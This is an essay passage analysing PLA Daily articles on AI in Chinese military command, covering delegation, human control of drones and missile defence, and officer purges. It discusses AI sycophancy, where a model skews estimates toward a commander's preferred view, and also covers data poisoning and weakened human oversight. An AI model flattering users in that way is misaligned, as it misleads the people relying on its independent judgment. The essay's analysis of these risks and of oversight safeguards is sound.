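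During one training flight, an unidentified contact appeared over the sea and aircraft went to investigate. The support officer used the system to order the ground crews into a different mode. In Shi and Wei's account, people give the orders, and the system relays them and tracks the results. They mention no predictions or machine-drafted plans, so what they describe is a dispatch system, which falls short of decision support and far short of fusion. It is probably useful and spares the crews many radio calls, though the reporters give no figures for the time saved.

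Another report that month, Li Yiyang and Wei Chenping's *Staff from Several Services Join the "Command Tent at Sea"*, concerned a destroyer flotilla of the Eastern Theater Command. In an earlier exercise with air force and rocket force units, incompatible data formats and slow transmission made the flotilla miss its best chance to intercept an attack, and the "enemy" hit one of its ships. In response, the flotilla brought staff officers from the air force and the theater's joint command into the command room of the destroyer *Xi'an*. When low-flying targets approached in the next exercise, an air force liaison officer called the air force to ask for radar data.

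This solution is sensible, but it relies on people sitting together rather than on machines. It also shows how much the battle-management article assumes. Zhang, Zhu and Chen start with a common digital language for all equipment, while the flotilla's officers were still debating late into the night how to connect different data links. Units in the flotilla's exercise also attacked with centrally assigned target data rather than claiming their own targets.

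A third July report, *The "Command Tent" Falls Quiet*, opens in a command hall where the reporter heard little except mouse clicks and the hum of equipment. The quiet suggests that the staff now work through screens instead of shouting, but it isn't evidence of how much of the planning the software does. Newspapers print unit reports to show progress, so a unit with a working AI planner would have been an attractive subject. None of these reports describes one, possibly because of secrecy or because these units didn't have one.

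### Advice that agrees with the commander

Fusion depends on the machine contradicting the officer when the evidence does. In June 2026 PLA Daily warned about *AI sycophancy*, the tendency of an AI model to tell users what they want to hear even when the evidence contradicts it. Liu Zhen reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the article called sycophancy a "severe threat" in command, intelligence and wargaming, and urged action against it.

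The article traced the problem to training methods and human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more common. People tend to like agreement, so the model can learn to agree. A commander who already favours an eastern attack then gets an assessment that exaggerates its advantages and passes over the alternatives. The commander takes this as independent confirmation, becomes more confident and asks an even more leading question next. The article called the result an "information cocoon".

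This complicates Zhang and Meng's proposal that the commander begin by giving the machine an initial intuition, which would show a sycophantic model what he wants to hear. They expect the machine to offer an opposing view when the data support one, but a model that has learned to please might not. Military rank could worsen the problem if later training uses senior officers' approval, because the machine would learn to agree with them, as junior officers have always had reasons to do.

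Better sensors won't solve this, because a model with the right facts may still skew its estimate toward the commander's view. Asking the machine for its estimate before the commander gives an opinion should help. The staff can then ask again in a new session with the opposite opinion attached. If the machine puts the chance of a northern attack at 60 percent for a commander who expects one and 35 percent for a commander who doesn't, the difference comes from the commander's opinion, not from evidence about the enemy. The test takes a few minutes at most, which is acceptable when planning a brigade's operation but might be too long in missile defence.

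The same model can therefore be reliable with one officer and unreliable with another. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) makes a related case for the US Army, arguing that armed forces should look beyond the model's reliability to the "cognitive fit" between people and machines in a team. Cognitive fit is a better standard for fusion than accuracy alone, but it doesn't replace accuracy, because a team can work together smoothly and still be wrong.

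### Bad data and hidden uncertainty

In May 2020 a contributor to PLA Daily pointed out that an AI system's reliability in war depends on more than good design, because each side tries to break into the other's systems, and algorithms are fragile when someone poisons their data. Takagi found the same worry in the 2023 articles, along with several more ordinary problems. Machine learning often needs labelled data, meaning examples that come with the right answer attached. Reconnaissance produces plenty of images and intercepted signals, but nobody has labelled them to show, for example, which tanks are inflatable decoys.

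Some of those contributors saw a more basic weakness in learning algorithms, which look for correlations that can mislead when drawn from incomplete and faulty data. Zhang and Meng treat the search for hidden correlations as a strength, since it extends a commander's knowledge from what people can understand to what machines can compute. Both views have some merit. A model might find that an enemy brigade switches on a certain radar an hour before it attacks. The pattern is valuable until the enemy learns of it and switches on the radar somewhere else. An officer who knew why the radar came on would have a better chance of spotting the trick.

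Filtering has a similar weakness. Zhang and Meng want algorithms to use anomalies as one clue to which reports matter. This works when anomalies are rare, but contributors in Takagi's survey expected damage, interference and deception to produce many of them on real battlefields. Keeping them all would overload the commander again, and dropping most of them could remove an important one.

Zhang, Zhu and Chen propose giving units the same trained model and the same rules before a battle, so that units that lose contact with one another still draw similar conclusions from partial information. This keeps them coordinated, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. If three drones each mistake a decoy for a real launcher ten percent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If they share a model and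 the same decoys fool all of them, the majority will be wrong ten percent of the time.

The three also want units to infer one another's intentions from movement alone. In their example, an attacking drone sees its partner climb and start jamming, concludes that the feint has begun, and strikes from the flank. But the partner might have climbed to dodge a missile, and with the radios silent, nobody could correct the mistake.

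*A Clear View of Uncertainty in Intelligentized Command* acknowledges that better sensing and faster computing have made the battlefield more transparent. But the uncertainty hidden in each step of the analysis adds up. A system might identify a target, work out the enemy's intention, predict the next move and rank the plans. If each step is right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right only about 66 percent of the time, yet the commander sees just a ranked list with one plan at the top.

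Such a list can hide uncertainty, as it did in the earlier choice between plans A and B. Plan B ranked first, with a 65 percent chance of success to plan A's 62. If the estimate of a northern attack could be off by ten points either way, plan A's actual chance of success could be anywhere from 55 to 69 percent. A commander who saw that range would know that the data couldn't settle the choice, and might send out another drone or keep a reserve, which the ranking alone would give no reason to do.

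## What commanders may delegate and what they must decide themselves

Nearly all of PLA Daily's contributors insist that the decision belongs to the commander. As long as it does, a commander who distrusts a ranked list of plans can reject it. But the contributors also want machines to do a great deal of the work before and after that decision, and some of that work involves making other decisions.

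In April 2023, for example, a contributor to PLA Daily (2023) wrote that an unmanned vehicle or aircraft should be able to keep formation, avoid threats and carry out a crewed vehicle's orders more or less by itself. People would set its starting point, its end state and the limits on how it gets from one to the other. This is *delegated authority*, the power to decide within set limits, which a commander gives and can take back. The articles taken together divide the work roughly as follows:

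| Stage | Left to machines | Kept for commanders |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the battlefield | Combining reports, finding patterns | Doubting the picture and cross-checking it |
| Planning | Drafting, comparing and ranking plans | Setting the aim, choosing the plan |
| Moving | Keeping formation, avoiding threats | Setting the end state and the limits |
| Fighting | Matching units to targets, adapting tactics within limits | Main actions, key points, thresholds for stepping in |
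| Afterwards | Reconstructing what happened | Answering for it |

The contributors disagree most about what commanders may delegate in combat. In the battle-management process that Zhang, Zhu and Chen describe, the units decide among themselves who attacks which target, a choice that many officers would call a command decision.

The defence ministry's public position is similar to the newspaper's. On 11 March 2026 the ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned in *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI* that giving algorithms power over life and death erodes ethics and responsibility in war. A spokesman's statement has more authority than a signed article, but Jiang was answering a question about the Pentagon's use of AI, and his criticism of the United States does not set a rule for Chinese officers.

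### Why a person should decide

PLA Daily called for an approach in which "humans plan and AI executes" in an article of 31 December 2024, reported in English in The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*. Commanders would develop the strategy and tactics, and AI would carry them out under human oversight. AI would also analyse data and suggest actions, but a commander would make the final decision.

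In the slogan, the machine carries out the commander's decision, while in the second proposal it gives advice before the commander decides. A machine that carries out a decision may have to make others. If a commander approves a plan to destroy the radars along a coast, the drones that execute it still have to decide which objects are radars. It is unclear which of these decisions is the "final" one.

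Responsibility is the best of the article's three reasons for reserving the final decision for commanders, because nobody can court-martial a program, however capable it becomes. According to The Star, the contributor argued that AI cannot reflect on its actions or take responsibility for them. Lim cites a 2025 article saying that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war.

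But the responsibility argument shows only that a person must answer for every attack, not that a person must approve every shot. Armies already hold commanders responsible for what subordinates do out of their sight. A commander could answer for a drone swarm in the same way if they could roughly foresee what it would do. If they couldn't, they would take the blame for something that no care could have prevented. The argument is therefore a good reason not to delegate decisions whose results a commander can't foresee, but it doesn't rule out all delegation.

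The argument that AI lacks originality is much weaker. The contributor wrote that AI works within predefined boundaries and often responds without originality, while people can adapt and exploit an enemy's weaknesses. But wargamers drew the opposite lesson from AlphaGo, and Zhang, Zhu and Chen expect software agents to discover new tactics in simulation. Even if AI were unoriginal, that would be a reason for people to write the plans. It would have little bearing on whether a person should approve each missile-defence shot, because that decision doesn't call for originality.

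The third reason was that human decisions protect against errors from AI's "black box". This protection depends on the officer having other evidence to check the AI's output against. If a program labels a vehicle a missile launcher, an officer can look at the drone's video and see that it is a milk tanker. But an officer may have no way to check a program's estimate that the chance of an attack from the north is 60 percent, and approving it then adds very little protection. AI sycophancy can weaken the check further.

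*How Command Skills Can Meet the Challenge of Algorithms*, from December 2026, gives two kinds of reason for leaving decisions to commanders. It says that people can understand complex situations, see into the nature of war and judge values, and that they bear ultimate responsibility. Understanding a situation is an ability that better software could match, so a rule based on it has to be defended again with each new model. Responsibility depends on moral and legal standing, and better software wouldn't change who has that.

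China's leadership has publicly reserved one specific decision for humans, whether to use nuclear weapons. Xi and US President Joe Biden agreed in Peru in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should make it. The case for a human decision is strongest here because using nuclear weapons is irreversible and has a political purpose.

### Sun and Li's four cautions

In *Harnessing Intelligent Technology While Embracing It*, Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan (2026) turn the general principle into advice for commanders. They accept that AI makes command faster and better informed, but warn about four ways commanders could misuse it.

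Sun and Li first warn that a constantly updated display can make a commander feel he has a "God's-eye view" of the battlefield when deepfakes, contaminated data and tricks played on algorithms have made the situation less clear. He may then underestimate the enemy or act on a false report. They advise commanders to compare sources and stay suspicious. Comparing sources works only if they are independent, and drones that share one model are not.

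Their second caution is against doing whatever the algorithm recommends. They write that a machine can help a commander "do things right", but "doing the right thing" still depends on people. They fear that some commanders will gradually become so dependent that they hand over even life-and-death decisions. They want the human to be the last and most important "gate", and to step in at once and take back the authority to decide if the system's orders conflict with the design of the operation.

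In a hypothetical operation, an armoured brigade has to cross a bridge at dawn. An AI system detects enemy trucks on the bridge and orders a missile strike. The strike would destroy the trucks efficiently but ruin the operation by damaging the bridge, so the commander cancels it and stops the system from choosing targets nearby.

The hard part is noticing when an order conflicts with the purpose of the operation, because no officer can check every order from a system that issues 300 an hour, or one every 12 seconds. Software would have to flag the conflicts, so the human check would again depend on a machine. This is tolerable if the software applies a simple fixed rule, such as no strikes within 300 metres of the bridge, but much less reassuring if the flag comes from the same model that ordered the strike.

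American military educators have similar worries. In a 2026 U.S. Army War College podcast, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf drew on many wargames to argue that AI is good at control but cannot master command, and that it may rush people into bad decisions. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that autonomy can erode the human decision loop as AI systems move from analysing to directing. An officer may then still have the right to refuse an option, even though the AI system has already determined which options the officer sees.

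Sun and Li also warn against micromanagement. When a network carries orders to every vehicle, a general is tempted to command a single tank. They tell commanders to resist this "impulse" and watch the whole battle, because focusing on one action takes attention away from the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to catch faulty machine orders, since a commander who stays out of the details will miss some of them. In June Zhu and Cai had suggested adjusting the level of detail to the mission, the complexity of the battlefield and the ability of subordinates. That rule is sensible, but it leaves the commander to judge all three.

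Finally, Sun and Li caution against delegating too much. Units that act alone may scatter the force, spread its fire too thinly or push ahead of their supplies. Without clear rules, they may also pursue destruction for its own sake, break the rules of engagement and cross political red lines. Sun and Li describe delegation as the means and control as the bottom line. They want commanders to keep a "moderate" degree of intervention in main actions, key points and thresholds, but don't define "moderate".

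### Delegating to people

*Drawing Combat Power from "Flexible Command"*, published in October 2026, recommends "dynamic authorization", in which a unit's authority changes with the situation. It lists this with cross-domain coordination and recovery from damage as ways to make command more agile. It says all of them must operate under centralized, unified command, so the commander can take back the authority he delegates.

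The newspaper's most concrete example of delegation involves sergeants. Li Feng (2026), in *Sergeant "Module Leaders" Take the Command Seat*, described an air force missile regiment in which battalion and company commanders used to control all the equipment and crews, which made the unit slow to react. The commanders now assign only the core task, and trained sergeants decide how to prepare the crews, move in convoy, camouflage the position and pack up the equipment. Li's examples of decisions left to sergeants do not include firing.

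One of these sergeants, Qin Jinchuan, expected his first plan for a move to be easy. His superiors rejected it on the spot because it covered how to operate the equipment but neglected concealment, emergencies and ammunition. He then learned from the battalion's officers how to judge a situation and coordinate with other units.

Li says the regiment became faster without any AI, though he gives no times. Delegating to sergeants also fully meets the responsibility argument, because a sergeant can answer for a decision. A fair test of a machine would compare it with this arrangement as well as with an overloaded headquarters that decides everything itself.

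### A unit that has lost contact

Sun and Li's rule is hardest to apply when contact is lost, because a commander can't take back authority over a unit that can't receive orders. The risk is realistic. *The Intelligentized Battlefield Forces Networks to Rebuild Their Resilience*, from November 2026, describes how Russian drones used thermal imaging to find Ukrainian Starlink terminals, which provide satellite internet. Attack drones and artillery then destroyed the terminals. The Ukrainians kept their command links open through a ground network, but an enemy can also attack a backup network.

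Zhang, Zhu and Chen, whose article appeared on the same day as Sun and Li's, want cut-off units to carry on using the model and rules they shared before the battle. They say the force would then be "out of contact but not out of control".

Suppose four drones are ordered to destroy radars along a strip of coast until 02:00. They lose contact at 00:30, and at 01:00 the two governments agree to a ceasefire. The drones keep to their area, attack only radars and cooperate perfectly for another hour. Zhang, Zhu and Chen would call this control, because the drones are still following the common plan. For Sun and Li, control also means that the commander can change the plan, which nobody can do once contact is lost.

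Limits set in advance partly reconcile the two articles. Sun and Li themselves ask for shared understanding and clear rules, and a commander who draws the boundary of the strip has decided where the drones may attack. But people want the power to intervene mainly for situations they didn't foresee, which a boundary set in advance doesn't cover.

An expiry time on the drones' authority to attack would help. If the authority lapsed after 20 minutes without contact, it would end at 00:50, before the ceasefire. With a 60-minute limit, it would end at 01:30, half an hour too late. But an enemy who knew about the shorter limit could stop the attack just by jamming the radios for 20 minutes.

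A better compromise is to let different powers expire at different times. Drones that have lost contact could indefinitely keep the authority to watch, dodge missiles and fly home, since a commander can tolerate mistakes in those tasks. Their authority to begin new attacks could lapse early. This form of dynamic authorization would still work under jamming, because each drone can measure the time since its last message on its own.

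A separate program should also enforce the limits by blocking any attack outside the strip or after the expiry time. Zhang, Zhu and Chen instead want to build the rules of engagement into the reasoning framework and numerical weights of the units' models. A learned rule can fail in a situation unlike those the model trained on, and an officer can't check it beforehand by reading the weights. The separate program is cruder, but engineers can test it.

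### When only seconds remain

The December 2024 article used missile defence as an example of human control. According to The Star, it said that even advanced autonomous systems typically rely on human operators for the final decision. The example is awkward because missile defence gives people the least time to approve a decision.

An anti-ship missile that comes over the horizon 27 kilometres away at 900 metres a second will arrive in 30 seconds. If the ship needs eight seconds to identify and track it, and must fire its interceptor at least 12 seconds before impact, an officer has ten seconds to approve. If four missiles arrive together and each needs separate approval, the officer has two and a half seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to find a reason not to approve.

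Requiring human approval would do more good before automatic fire is switched on than before each shot. The captain can decide whether the threat justifies automatic fire and in which directions to allow it, and can limit it to objects flying faster than any airliner. An officer would then supervise the system as it fires, ready to intervene. The captain's decision might take ten minutes and involve real judgment, whereas approving each shot would mostly produce a record of approval.

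This reasoning doesn't apply to most attacks. A ship's crew that waits too long may die, but an attacker who waits usually loses only a target, and may avoid killing the wrong people. It would be a mistake to base the standard for all decisions on missile defence just because it is the most urgent case. Sun and Li sort actions by importance, but how long a decision can wait and whether anyone can undo it seem to matter at least as much.

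### Counting the promise

Lim found that the number of PLA Daily articles explicitly giving a human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations, or responsibility for them, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513. Lim collected more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and used keywords to select about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control.

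Articles making the promise therefore grew 3.4-fold, or about 19 percent a year, while AI coverage grew 2.6-fold, or about 15 percent a year. The share of AI articles making the promise rose from 4.7 to 6.1 percent. Lim concludes that enthusiasm for AI hasn't crowded out the promise, and the figures support that. They are weaker evidence that the newspaper has become more insistent. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so most of the increase probably came from greater coverage of that subject.

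Lim searched the full texts for phrases such as "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop", and neither a person nor a classifier sorted the articles individually. The search could count a news item about an American system because it uses one of these phrases, and could miss a writer who calls the commander a "gate". Lim therefore presents the numbers as a measure of how often the newspaper frames the issue in certain ways. The search also can't identify an article like Zhang, Zhu and Chen's, which never disputes the commander's authority but leaves the commander little to do after giving the order.

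The newspaper mostly defends the commander's authority in professional terms, using operational language well over 20 times as often as the language of party control. Lim warns against reading too much into this, because defending commanders' authority can also protect the officer corps against politicians.

### The purges

On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim calls them the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. That meant five of the six members Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022 were gone. When Lim wrote in August, the only members left were Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had made his career in discipline inspection.

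Lim sees a contradiction between these purges and the newspaper's promise, because the PLA insists that experienced commanders are irreplaceable just as it is running out of them. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul studied thousands of Chinese procurement requests and concluded that the leadership may want AI to compensate for a weak officer corps, but Lim found almost no support in PLA Daily for using AI this way.

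Lim thinks the purges also weaken the AI that might compensate for them. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report only good news, and planning software relies on their reports. If a brigade with 60 percent of its vehicles in working order reports 90 percent, the software may assign it an attack that requires 75 percent. An experienced commander might know the brigade well enough to object. Lim acknowledges that targeting systems that rely on sensors are much less exposed to false reports.

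In PLA Daily, Lim found some 340 articles linking AI to the quality or management of data, and mentions of data fabrication rose from six in 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. None of the articles connected the pressure of a purge to the data that military AI would use. Officers may not have seen the connection, or nobody may be able to print it in the commission's own newspaper. The second explanation seems more likely, and Lim's argument requires only that one to be true.

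The best reply to Lim is that the rule concerns authority, which comes with the office regardless of the holder's experience. A new brigade commander is as responsible for an attack as a veteran. Buying software to help inexperienced officers is also compatible with letting them decide, since decision support is meant to help them do so. Most of the decisions Sun and Li discuss fall to officers far below the commission, where training can replace lost skill sooner.

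This reply resolves the contradiction, but the danger remains. Human approval is useful only if the person giving it can recognise a bad recommendation and dares to reject it. Inexperience makes bad recommendations harder to recognise. Fear could stop officers from rejecting them, because an officer who follows the machine and fails can blame the machine, while one who overrules it and fails cannot.

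PLA Daily has published its own account of how the political campaign affects commanders. *The Change of Style behind an Exercise Plan* (Tang Chongding and colleagues, August 2026) describes how Li Zhenlin, a deputy company commander in an air force unit, assembled a plan of more than 30 pages from old templates. When his colleagues asked what evidence supported his interception distance and whether he had surveyed the jamming in the area, he had no answer. He and his colleagues then revised the plan more than ten times. The reporters credit "political rectification" with the change in style.

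The story is plausible, and a human check needs officers who question one another's numbers. But it concerns junior officers in one unit, whom the newspaper chose as a good example. They could also safely criticise a deputy company commander's plan, so the story is weak evidence of whether they would correct a general's.
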